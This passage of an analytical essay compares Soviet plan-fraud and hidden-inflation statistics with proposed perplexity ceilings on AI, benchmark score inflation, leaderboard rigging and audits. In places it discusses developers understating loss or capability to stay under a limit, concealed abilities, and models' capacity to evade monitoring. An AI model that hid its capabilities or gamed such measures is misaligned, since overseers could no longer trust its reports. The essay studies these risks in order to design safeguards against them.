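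They suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a possible yardstick. If a model always gives the word that actually comes next a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. If it gives that word one in four, its perplexity is 4. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Lower is better for both.

A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that most AI methods draw on intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. He published OpenAI's own figures, although they would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress.

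The proposal is far from a working rule. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to developers that broke it.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures in return, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

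Loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for tasks such as solving problems and writing code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

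| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit set at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity does not capture progress after pretraining, and he wanted limits to use other measurements too. Kaplan's figures are therefore a strong argument against relying on loss alone, but not against including it.

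Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game the measure. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his essay, he argued that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model. His third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

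Kaplan works for OpenAI's main rival, but independent researchers agree with him about gaming. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say that perplexity can be gamed, and that a limit on it would need either good faith or skilled auditors who could read a company's training methods and data. They add that auditors might sometimes struggle to tell whether a change in training was gaming or ordinary research.

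They nevertheless support the proposal because a number is harder to manipulate than a general promise to show that a model is safe, and because they expect auditors to notice the worst abuses and tighten the rules. The proposal may also be better than a limit on computing power alone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who prefers perplexity because much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently. Kaplan's disclosures support that point. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a cap at that level would not have affected them.

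### How a ceiling reverses a quota

People who fall just short of a quota or just over a ceiling are tempted to misreport. A manager who produced 97 tons against a quota of 100 wants to report 100. If models may not exceed 100 on some measure of capability, a developer whose model scores 103 wants to report 99, while one whose model scores 97 has no reason to misreport.

Held-out questions are a good defence against inflated scores but a poor one against understated ones. A model that scores highly on new questions under secure conditions must be able to answer them, but a low score may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the test failed to bring it out. Larsen and colleagues therefore want auditors to look for abilities a company has concealed, as well as to check its figures.

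People who design limits on AI development already expect companies to look for ways around them. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to restrict the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. They looked for a definition of this work that would still hold if companies changed or redescribed their projects to avoid it. They would rather count some harmless work towards the limit than miss work that speeds up AI progress.

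A ceiling could also create something like the hidden reserves of Soviet factories. Larsen and colleagues point out that a company could obey a limit on perplexity while still discovering better training methods. If the limit were relaxed, or the company decided to break it, the company could apply those methods all at once and gain much of the capability the limit had held back. Unlike a factory's undeclared machines, this reserve would build up even if the company was honest, so Larsen and colleagues would also limit research into better methods.

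Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. If high readings on these measures brought restrictions, developers would have a reason to understate them too. Some of the most important readings would come from models that the public never sees. The system with the lowest loss on Anthropic's published curve is one it uses internally and has not released, so no customer could notice if its reported capabilities were too low. To address this, Kaplan proposes placing outside auditors inside the companies.

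## Whether false reporting rose with pressure, and what it did to growth figures

Premise 4 is that reports overstated results and that the overstatement grew with pressure. The court and party files prove the first part for the enterprises they cover. The second part matters more for judging trends, because a constant exaggeration cancels out when one year is compared with the next.

### Nove's law of equal cheating

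In 1956 Alec Nove argued that false reports raised the reported level of Soviet output but probably not its reported growth rate. He saw no reason for managers and their accountants to falsify more in one year than in another. Harrison calls this the law of "equal cheating".

If an industry produces 100 tons one year and 110 the next, its true growth is 10 percent. Its reported growth depends on its padding, the fictitious output its managers add, measured as a share of real output.

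| Padding in the first year | Padding in the second year | Reported output (tons) | Reported growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 105, then 115.5 | 10% |
| 5% | 15% | 105, then 126.5 | 20% |
| 15% | 5% | 115, then 115.5 | 0.4% |

In general:

1 + reported growth = (1 + true growth) × (1 + padding this year) / (1 + padding last year)

A rise in padding doubles the reported growth rate in this example, while a fall in padding makes the industry appear to stop growing. Either effect lasts only a year. If padding stays at 15 percent, reported growth returns to 10 percent the following year. Spread over 20 years, a rise in padding from 5 to 15 percent adds about half a percentage point a year to reported growth.

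Gregory Grossman thought the law had an "unmerited throne" because economists had accepted it without testing it. He and Stephen Shenfield both suspected that managers lied more when their plans were harder to meet. If so, reported growth would exceed true growth by the most in the years when Soviet leaders raised their demands fastest, and the leaders could take the figures as proof that pressure worked. Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman (1962), in *The Data*, were closer to Nove's view. They doubted that overstatement had risen systematically over time, except in comparison with the early Soviet and prerevolutionary years.

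### Three peaks in the party files

Harrison tested the law on the party control commission's cases from 1943 to 1962, which he sorted by the year of each fraud. The number of cases peaked during the war, again in 1952, Stalin's last full year in power, and most sharply in 1960. After each peak it fell to zero or close to it.

A peak in recorded cases could mean more fraud or more policing. A burst of policing followed the secret decree of July 1946, for example. Russian courts held about 40 trials in the busiest month and fewer each month after that. By June 1947 the Russian justice minister was asking to be excused from his monthly reports because hardly any new cases were coming in.

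Harrison thinks the peaks in the party commission's cases were waves of fraud. The commission mainly investigated, and four out of five of its cases ended in a transfer or something milder. Leaders who wanted to make an example of someone used the police and the courts. The commission's caseload also rose in the late 1950s, while it was neglecting warnings about false reports.

Harrison's best evidence is the size of the frauds. In a crackdown, officials pursue offences they used to ignore, so the average case should get smaller as the number of cases rises. Harrison found instead that the average loss per case was about 12 percent larger for each extra case in a year. At that rate, the typical fraud would be about three times as large in a year with ten more cases than another.

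The sample is very small for such a conclusion. The 88 proven cases amount to fewer than five a year, and Harrison knew the loss in rubles for only 46 of them. He counted each fraud once for every year it lasted, which gave him 59 observations from at most 20 years. Nearly all the wartime cases involved unfinished work, whereas the last wave consisted largely of farm schemes with fictitious sales and double counting, which cost more on average. The link between the number of frauds and their size may partly reflect this shift from factories to farms.

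Stricter policing the following year may also have raised the 1960 peak. The Riazan scandal broke in January 1961, and in May the government introduced prison terms of up to three years for false reporting. Harrison dated cases by the offence, so any 1960 fraud reported during this crackdown counts towards 1960. The losses still suggest that fraud did increase.

### Pressure or imitation

Two of the three waves of false reporting came at times of obvious pressure. During the war the army needed tanks at once, and in the late 1950s Khrushchev was demanding meat and housing faster than they could be produced. In Harrison's simple model, a manager divides his resources between producing goods and faking them. A higher quota makes him do more of both, while a failed harvest makes him produce less and fake more.

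But Harrison could not match the waves to changes in economic conditions. Growth became much steadier during the 1950s, yet fraud reached its highest peak at the end of the decade. He found no obvious trigger for the 1952 wave either. No comparable series exists for the first five-year plan, when targets were least attainable.

Harrison suggests that managers, unsure how risky it was to lie, watched what happened to colleagues who lied and copied one another. Steady growth may also have made planners more trusting, and managers less afraid that a sudden shortage would expose them. He compares the result to a financial bubble in which the overvalued asset was the promise to meet Khrushchev's targets. The Riazan case fits this account, since other provinces imitated its pledges, but Harrison infers the copying mainly from the lack of another explanation.

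Evidence from modern companies gives more support to the idea that large rewards encourage fraud. Harrison cites a 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey of about 3,000 firms in 54 countries. Accounting fraud had occurred in 6.6 percent of the firms that paid senior executives no performance-related bonus, 10.5 percent of those where bonuses made up as much as half of pay, and 15.5 percent of those where they made up more. Among firms with falling sales, 11.7 percent reported fraud, compared with 10.9 percent of the rest. Fraud was therefore linked much more closely to large bonuses than to falling sales, although firms that pay large bonuses may differ in other ways too.

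Lower targets would not necessarily have made Soviet managers honest. Harrison and Kim (2001), in *Plan, siphoning and corruption in the Soviet command economy*, model a manager who can use corruptly obtained resources to produce more, and so meet the plan more honestly. On their account, easing the pressure could reduce one kind of dishonesty but encourage another, and they link the easier plans of the 1970s to a spread of disloyal behaviour.

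### What the lies did to the totals

Harrison concludes that plan fraud probably didn't bias long-run growth figures but may have distorted those for particular years. A factory that reported next month's output early still had to produce it eventually. Officials were also supposed to correct the figures once they had proved fraud, and the published totals for Soviet meat production in 1960 and 1961 were slightly below the 1959 figure. But the leadership wanted to move on from the Riazan affair, and statisticians never revised figures after publication, so the record may still include some falsely reported meat.

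Riazan province overstated its 1959 output by about 90,000 tons. Soviet farms were delivering roughly 8 million tons a year, so this added about 1 percent to the national figure. A dozen provinces cheating on that scale would have added more than 13 percent, enough to make a bad year look very good.

### The "unchanged" prices of 1926/27

A much larger distortion came from the way planners valued new products. This led to hidden inflation, a rise in prices that statisticians mistake for a rise in output, which could happen in the Soviet Union even when nobody filed a false report.

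Planners used 1926/27 prices for goods that factories had sold that year. A new product had no such price, so according to *Prices, Planners, and Producers*, it usually entered the lists at the price its maker charged at the start of production, when costs were highest. By then general inflation had also raised all costs. Soviet prices rose between three and five times from 1928 to 1937, depending on how they are weighted.

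A hypothetical factory made 100 buckets in 1926/27, worth 10 rubles each. By 1934 a bucket sells for 30 rubles. The factory now makes only 50 buckets and uses the freed labour and metal to make five pumps, which sell for 300 rubles each.

| | Value in 1934 prices (rubles) | Value in "unchanged" prices (rubles) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 buckets | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 buckets and 5 pumps | 3,000 | 2,000 |

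The factory uses the same resources and its goods sell for the same total, but its official output doubles because the plan counts a pump as 30 buckets, although it sells for the price of ten.

The error grows when the factory learns to make pumps cheaply. If their price falls to 150 rubles and the factory makes ten instead of five, official output rises by 75 percent, from 2,000 to 3,500 rubles. The true increase is between 33 and 50 percent, depending on whether one values the pumps at their new or old price.

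Planners knew about the problem. In a 1934 comparison, the official prices of new metal products were often four or five times those of imports. From 1935, an enterprise had to reduce a new product's price in line with how much the price of a similar, older product had risen. If our factory compared its pump with a bucket, whose price had tripled, it would have to enter the pump at 100 rubles. But it could instead choose another pump that had entered the lists only the year before, at an inflated price, and reduce its own pump's price by almost nothing.

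Correcting past mistakes was also hard, because statisticians followed a rule that price revisions should not normally change a ministry's total by more than 1 percent. They could cut the official price of furniture only because they were raising the prices of timber and plywood at the same time. The rule protected growth figures the government had already published.

In samples of older products, official prices did not rise significantly around the time of the 1935 reform, so a manager could not beat his plan just by charging more for the same product. He had to introduce a product that was new or that he could present as new.

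### How large hidden inflation was

Harrison (2000), in *Soviet Industrial Production, 1928 to 1955*, estimates that hidden inflation in those years was between 150 and 200 percent for industry as a whole. The official figures, corrected for small workshops, show output rising 17-fold, compared with about six- or sevenfold in the best Western estimates. In annual terms, official growth was about 11 percent and true growth about 7 percent.

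Lies could hardly explain a gap that size. If every enterprise had reported honestly in 1928 and hidden a 22 percent shortfall in 1955, the average in the party cases, reports would have overstated 1955 output by 28 percent. That would have added less than one percentage point a year to reported growth, while hidden inflation added about four. The Western economists who first studied the official figures rejected deliberate fabrication and looked for a calculation method that would exaggerate growth without anyone ordering lies.

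Hidden inflation depended on how quickly industry brought out new products and whether prices were rising, not simply on pressure from Moscow. In wartime, mass production made weapons much cheaper, so new models were listed at low prices. Official figures put defence output in 1944 at 3.1 times the 1940 level, but an independent estimate puts it at 3.9 times. The official figures therefore understated weapons production when the need for weapons was desperate and some factory directors were lying about their plans.

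The machinery figures are harder to judge. For 1932, independent estimates of civilian machinery output range from 1.9 to 3.8 times the 1928 level, compared with an official 4.0 for all machinery. Stalin's machinery total for the first five-year plan could therefore have been nearly right or about twice the true figure. For 1937, the most careful estimate is higher than the official one, at roughly 13 times the 1928 level compared with 10.

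Even an accurate machinery figure could inflate the total for industry, because measuring output in unchanged prices gave the fastest-growing branches too much weight and consumer goods too little. In 1937 heavy industry, defence and machine-building made up 50 percent of industrial output in unchanged prices but only 35 percent in the prices factories charged.

### Rival estimates of Soviet growth

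Official statistics put Soviet national income in 1950 at 8.4 times its 1928 level. The main Western estimates are 2.3 to 2.5 times, and the Russian economist Grigorii Khanin's is only 1.7. The choice of prices, and not just inflated figures, explains some of these differences. The American economist Abram Bergson calculated that national income rose by 175 percent between 1928 and 1937 at 1928 prices, but by only 62 percent at 1937 prices. Neither figure is false. They differ because machines were scarce and expensive in 1928, so using that year's prices gives the rapid growth in machine output more weight.

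The CIA produced the best-known Western estimates for the years after 1950. Harrison's *Economic Growth and Slowdown* (2002) compares them with the official figures and Khanin's.

| Average annual growth | Official | CIA | Khanin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 10.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% |
| 1960–65 | 6.5% | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| 1965–70 | 7.7% | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 1970–75 | 5.7% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| 1975–80 | 4.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
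| 1980–85 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 1985–87 | 3.0% | 2.7% | 2.0% |

At the official rates, national income grew almost 11-fold over the whole period, while at the CIA's and Khanin's rates it grew about fourfold. The comparison is rough, because the CIA counted services that the other two left out. But all three show substantial growth that slowed sharply by the early 1980s. *Rise and decline of the Soviet economy* also finds real growth followed by a slowdown, from more than 5 percent a year between 1928 and 1970 to 2 percent in the early 1980s.

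If reports had exaggerated output by the same proportion every year, official growth would have matched true growth. Instead, official growth was two or three percentage points higher every year, which means that the exaggeration kept building up. By 1987 the official index had risen more than three times as much since 1950 as the CIA's. But the gap in growth rates was fairly steady after 1960, so anyone who looked only at the trend in official growth would still have noticed the slowdown.

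The CIA also made its own estimates of Soviet industrial growth. Official rates exceeded the CIA's by 2.2 percentage points a year in 1951–55, 0.8 in 1956–60 and 2.0 in 1966–70. The gap was smallest in 1956–60, the period that included most of the late-1950s wave of plan fraud. But the CIA built its index mostly from official figures for physical output, so a ton of steel invented by a manager would appear in both estimates, and the small gap doesn't show that managers were honest in those years.

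Inflation also varied between branches, which distorted comparisons. Official figures for 1966–70 show machinery output growing 11.7 percent a year, about twice the 5.7 percent for iron and steel. The CIA's figures were 7.0 and 5.0 percent, which reduced machinery's lead from 6 percentage points to 2.

Economists still disagree about how much to lower the official figures. Khanin preferred the lower of the early Western estimates, and in *Whether soviet economy needs to be protected by the crafty figures?* he defends his own estimates as consistent with Soviet success in the Second World War and in the 1950s and 1960s. Harrison objects to the habit of trusting an estimate more because it is lower. Some low estimates were based on only a few dozen kinds of machine and missed improvements in quality. Economists agreed even less about the size of the economy than about its growth, with estimates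 of Soviet income per person in the 1980s ranging from 12 to 57 percent of the American level.

### Applying the test to AI scores

A proper test of premise 4 for AI would need the scores that developers claimed at many launches, independent reruns of the same tests, and a measure of the pressure on each developer, such as how recently a rival had overtaken it. No dataset has all three. SPAR's comparison of 194 scores includes claimed scores and reruns but no measure of pressure. Llama 4 is an example of what one company did at one launch, so we can't tell from it whether inflation rises with pressure.

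Nove's argument still helps in interpreting benchmark scores. Suppose two developers' models truly score 50 and 52 percent one year, and 70 and 72 the next. The first developer adds five points to each of its scores by using favorable test setups, and the second adds one. The published scores are then 55 and 53, followed by 75 and 73. Readers correctly see that both models improved by 20 points, but wrongly rank the first developer ahead in both years. As with Soviet machinery and steel, unequal inflation distorts comparisons more than trends.

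If competition led the first company to increase its padding from one point to six, it would report a gain of 25 points instead of 20. That would be a serious exaggeration, but most of the gain would still be real.

The gains of the past two years are far larger than that. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, checked 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that models would reach 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September. Padding would have to account for 62 points of that score to make his forecast right, but the average gap in SPAR's comparison was five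 points.

Some of Todd's evidence doesn't depend on test scores. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by his count they reached $100 billion in July. Revenue is an indirect measure of ability, since customers may pay for things that turn out not to work, but a developer can't raise it by rewording a test's instructions.

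### A proof that a computer has checked

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

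The usual ways of inflating a score don't work on such a result. Claude could not have memorised the proof from its training data, because nobody had found one. A large amount of computing may have helped, but the theorem is true regardless. Best-of-*K* selection makes no difference either, since a proof found on the thousandth attempt is as valid as one found on the first.

A company can still choose which successes to announce. One proof doesn't show how many other problems the model failed to solve, or how much it can do without an expert. A mathematician and a model produced this proof together. Alpöge guided the work until, in a remark Mowshowitz quotes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

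It also comes from a field where computers can check the answer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but think that people and organisations will determine how fast its effects arrive. A correct proof is weak evidence that a model can decide which products a company should drop, and a proof checker can't verify whether that decision was good.

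This gap could exaggerate overall progress even if every developer reported honestly, much as the unchanged prices did by giving machinery too much weight. Benchmarks need a scoring rule, so they favour tasks with checkable answers. If models gain 40 points on such tasks and 10 on open-ended ones, a customer who divides work evenly between the two sees an average gain of 25 points, while an index that gives checkable tasks 90 percent of the weight shows 37.

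## Attempts to stop false reporting

The Soviet government tried to make plan reports more reliable by imprisoning managers who lied, changing the figures it used to judge managers, and sending in outside inspectors. Lawmakers and benchmark designers are now trying milder versions of these remedies on AI developers.

### The decree of July 1946

On 16 July 1946 a secret decree called false plan reports a "criminal, anti-state practice" and condemned prosecutors and courts for being too lenient. The courts then became stricter. According to Harrison, they convicted 242 of the 249 people prosecuted between October 1946 and January 1947. Most went to prison, and four received death sentences. When a court gave a suspended sentence, officials in Moscow appealed.

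The campaign was harsh but very small. It had led to 160 trials by June 1947. By comparison, courts sentenced more than 5,000 people in a 1947 campaign against bribery, and in 1948 they jailed over 300,000 people for six years or more for theft of state property. The campaign faded within months. Kazakhstan's courts heard no false reporting cases after April 1947, and that December a local official asked Moscow whether he still had to report on them.

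The decree may have frightened managers into honesty for a while. In June 1947 the Russian justice minister wrote that none of the recent cases involved a fraud committed since the decree. But the party control commission's files show a new wave of fraud in 1952 and a larger one in 1960.

The effect of the May 1961 decree, which set prison terms of up to three years, is harder to judge. Recorded cases fell after it, but the commission's files on plan fraud end in 1962. Khrushchev's meat campaign had also collapsed by then, so local leaders had fewer impossible promises to cover up. Former officials interviewed in the 1980s still described false reporting as widespread.

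### Who was spared

Harrison used the trials of 1946 and 1947 to work out what made sentences longer. Each additional defendant added about five months to the average sentence and more than a year to the longest one, which he takes to be the ringleader's. Judges therefore seem to have punished conspiracy as well as fraud. The size of the fraud had a less consistent effect on sentence length.

Sentences also varied by location. Each doubling of the distance from Moscow added about seven months to the average sentence, and ringleaders tried in Russia got nearly two years less than those tried in other republics. Harrison suggests that managers near the capital had better connections or were more valuable to the regime. The evidence comes from fewer than 60 trials, and for each measure of sentencing, only one of the two factors mattered.

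Many managers who filed false reports were never tried. The party commission's investigators considered prosecution in only about one proven case in seven, and some prosecutors dropped charges because the manager had already changed jobs. Harrison found no link between the penalty and the size of the fraud. The average loss was 1.7 million rubles in the party cases and about 124,000 in the trials. Wages less than doubled between 1946 and 1961, so inflation explains little of the difference.

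A manager who lied risked a severe punishment but was unlikely to receive it. If one liar in 100 goes to prison for three years, the average penalty is about 11 days. Harrison cites research finding that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity, and he thinks the Soviet system wrongly relied on severity. It usually ignored or forgave false reports but punished a few managers very harshly.

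### What American law says about false AI claims

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. It also forbids the largest developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

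The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers incidents such as an AI-assisted attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A developer could therefore break the law by inventing a reassuringly low score on a biological weapons test, but almost certainly not by inventing a high score in mathematics.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will let the state's attorney general sue large AI developers for making false statements or failing to file required reports. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A first fine would therefore be less than 0.2 percent of any covered company's annual revenue.

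The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is better placed to act on ordinary benchmark claims, because federal law forbids deceptive business practices of any kind. The FTC also expects companies to have evidence for factual claims before advertising them. In April 2025 it accused Workado, which sells software that detects AI-written text, of advertising 98 percent accuracy when an independent test had found 53 percent on general text. Workado agreed to stop making such claims without reliable evidence.

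A developer that used an invented benchmark score to sell a model could face the same charge. A real score from a test setup that favored the model would be harder to challenge, because the FTC would have to show that the score was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, so the investigation may not cover benchmark scores.

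The Workado case shows that American law can be used against a company that publishes a false accuracy figure. It isn't evidence that the law makes developers report more honestly, and the Soviet record suggests that it won't without regular enforcement. Soviet informers had little protection from the bosses they accused. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, which may help more than its fines because employees can see test runs that outsiders can't.

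### Sales instead of gross output

In 1965 the Soviet leadership tried to change what managers had to report. In *On Improving Industrial Management*, the premier, Alexei Kosygin (1965), told the party's Central Committee that judging factories by gross output did not encourage them to make goods people needed. A factory could fulfil its plan with shoddy goods that nobody bought. He proposed judging factories by the value of the goods they sold, their profit, and their profit per ruble of buildings and equipment.

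Gross output also counted unfinished goods, and those figures were easy to manipulate. Kushnirsky, an economist who had worked for almost 14 years at a Gosplan research institute, explains in *Soviet Planning* that managers understated their unfinished goods when planning and overstated them when reporting results. Under the new rules, goods counted only once a purchaser had accepted them. Supporters of the reform argued that this put production, in the words of *Liberman Reforms*, "under the economic control of purchasers".

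Purchasers had very little control because they still depended on powerful suppliers and, as Kushnirsky describes, agreed to whatever terms suited those suppliers. A sales target doesn't enable a customer to refuse bad steel if he can't get steel elsewhere.

Switching to more expensive materials raised sales just as it had raised gross output, as long as the customer accepted the product. Kushnirsky reports that managers concentrated on goods that used a lot of materials and bought-in parts.

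Price rises also made targets somewhat easier to meet. Planners deliberately underestimated future price rises in the hope of restraining them, and average prices usually ended up 0.5 to 1 percent higher than planned. That difference could be enough for a factory just short of its target to meet it and keep its bonus.

Sales targets encouraged waste in the energy industries. Power and gas suppliers that were behind on their plans pressed customers to take as much energy as possible at the end of the year. The government abolished the sales target for both industries in 1974 and 1975, after the world energy crisis.

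### Patching the indicators

Planners responded to these problems by adding more controls. Kosygin had cut the number of labour targets from four to one, but in 1973 the government restored the productivity target. The number of Gosplan's central product allocations fell from about 4,000 before the reform to 2,700 at the end of the 1960s, but returned to almost 4,000 by 1981.

One correction dealt directly with factories that overproduced easy goods and neglected difficult ones. From 1976 and 1977, planners calculated bonuses as if extra deliveries on one contract could not make up for shortfalls on another:

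sales counted for the bonus = planned sales − shortfalls on individual contracts

In 1954, the iron and steel ministry finished 173,000 tons ahead of its total plan for rolled metal, despite falling 265,000 tons short on particular products. Under the new rule, applied to tons, it would have been 265,000 tons short of the plan.

A rule penalizing factories for missed deliveries took 128 million rubles out of bonus funds in 1979, but Kushnirsky found that deliveries barely improved. Plans and contracts changed so often that officials struggled to tell which shortfalls were the factory's fault.

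In 1979 the government turned to net output, which leaves out bought materials. Each product received a fixed value:

net output = production workers' wages × (1 + *K*) + standard profit

*K* is the ratio of managers' and other staff's pay to production workers' wages. If workers earn 10 rubles making a product, *K* is 0.3 and the standard profit is 7 rubles, the product's net output is 20 rubles (10 for workers' wages, 3 for other staff's pay and 7 for profit). This figure is the same whether the steel in the product costs 80 rubles or 160, so a factory can no longer raise its reported output by using more expensive steel.

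But another product that needs twice as much labour and carries twice the standard profit counts for 40 rubles. In 1981, when the new measure had hardly come into use, Kushnirsky predicted that factories would start choosing products that needed a lot of labour. Hewett (1984) judged that the decree introducing the measure was "virtually stillborn" and that the reforms of 1965 had had no lasting impact.

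Even Soviet analysts had trouble judging the 1965 reform. *Problems of Raising Efficiency*, a Soviet article on its results, says that existing reports lacked the data needed to explain why profits had risen. Factories might have become more efficient or benefited from higher prices. The gap that the CIA found in 1977 between ministries' totals and the output of individual products suggests that the reform had not made the totals reliable.

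### New benchmarks for old

Kushnirsky describes a cycle at Gosplan in which planners introduced a new indicator as a fix, specialists wrote memos about its faults once they became clear, and another indicator replaced it a few years later. OpenAI went through the same cycle in months with SWE-bench Verified and its replacement, SWE-Bench Pro.

Replacing an AI benchmark still achieves more than most of the Soviet changes did, because a model can't have memorised questions written after it was trained, whereas a Soviet manager could often use an old trick on a new indicator. SWE-Bench Pro measured real progress for several months despite its faults. Some benchmarks now get new questions regularly, such as LiveBench, which adds questions based on recent information every month.

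Designers can also change how they combine scores. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many test sets a developer would have to train a given model on to move it to the top of a leaderboard. They assumed that this training would raise the model's score to 100 percent on those sets and leave its other scores unchanged.

Suppose a leaderboard combines ten tests. An ordinary model scores 50 on each, and the leader scores 70. If the leaderboard averages the scores, the ordinary model can match the leader by training on four of the tests, because four scores of 100 and six of 50 average 70.

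An average win rate is the share of rivals a model beats on each test, averaged across all the tests. It doesn't measure how far ahead the model is. Suppose an ordinary model beats half its rivals on each test, and the leader beats 95 percent. If training on a test lets the ordinary model beat every rival on that test, it must train on nine of every ten tests to match the leader's average.

Gordienko and colleagues did the calculation for two real leaderboards. One covers 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, and the other covers 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The table gives the number of test sets needed for the median model.

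| Scoring rule | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Majority of tests against each rival | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Average win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The models most likely to take first place are already near the top, and they need much less help than the median model under any rule. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on five tasks or fewer would be enough for about 44 of the 4,507 models to take first place under the average score. Under the average win rate, it would be enough for about 22, including some of the strongest contenders.

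The assumptions also favour a developer that cheats, because leaked questions do not always produce a perfect score, as the Soofi S case shows. But a developer that trains on every test in a collection can win under any of these rules.

Finding the smallest set of tests to train on is NP-hard when a leaderboard uses the average win rate, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This offers little protection in practice, because Gordienko and colleagues found exact answers for both leaderboards with standard software.

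Ranking by win rate also has a drawback, because adding or removing a third model can change which of two others ranks higher. HELM, the Stanford project behind the MMLU leaderboard, used win rates at first, but in 2025 it chose average scores for a newer leaderboard, partly for this reason. The calculations show that the scoring rule changes how much a developer would have to manipulate, but nobody has tested whether developers cheat less when the rule is harder to manipulate.

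### Inspectors who did not work for the factory

From the 1930s the Soviet armed forces had their own representatives check weapons before accepting them. As the buyer, the military had an obvious reason to care whether a gun worked. These checks may help explain why Soviet guns were so much better than consumer goods such as matches. But weapons factories also got priority for good materials and skilled workers, so inspection doesn't fully explain the difference.

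In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev's government gave state inspectors in civilian industry the power to refuse a factory's goods. Between April and June they rejected 20 percent fewer products than in the first three months of that year. The CIA's *The Soviet Quality Control Campaign* lists this as a success and mentions that workers had become more aware of quality, but it also describes signs that enterprises were getting around the inspectors.

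Rejections can fall because goods improve or because inspectors relax their standards. Industrial growth rose from 0.6 to 2.4 percent over the same months, which fits either explanation. Inspectors were on a different payroll from the factory's staff, but one who rejected too many goods would still hold up production and come into conflict with the factory, its ministry and the leaders who wanted growth.

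### Disclosure and audits

The simplest way for a developer to let outsiders judge an AI score is to publish how it obtained the score. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued voluntary draft guidance, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It covers choosing a suitable benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results.

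Such guidance could help if companies followed it, since nearly all the published results that Reuel and colleagues examined omitted at least one basic setting. With the settings, a reader could see that one company allowed five attempts and another allowed one. But disclosing a test setup would not reveal contamination, which outsiders could find in Soofi S only because its training data was public.

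LMArena's rule changes since the Llama 4 affair include marking some heavily tested models' scores as provisional until they receive 2,000 new votes. This should reduce the inflation from private testing but not eliminate it. Messing's estimate of a 10-point gain from private testing was based on 3,464 votes. If LMArena combines the new votes with that many old ones, about 6 of the 10 points remain.

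Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers from 2028. It is the first American state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law is similar to California's and New York's, so auditors will probably focus on safety and have little reason to check a programming score. The audits' value will depend on whether auditors can see training data and unpublished tests, and whether they risk losing the client if they are critical. No results will be available for at least a year.

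CAISI's private programming test showed a gap between DeepSeek's model and its American rivals that public science questions did not. Held-out tests like this can expose a weak model, but it is less clear how they change what developers do beforehand.

### Drawing the test at random

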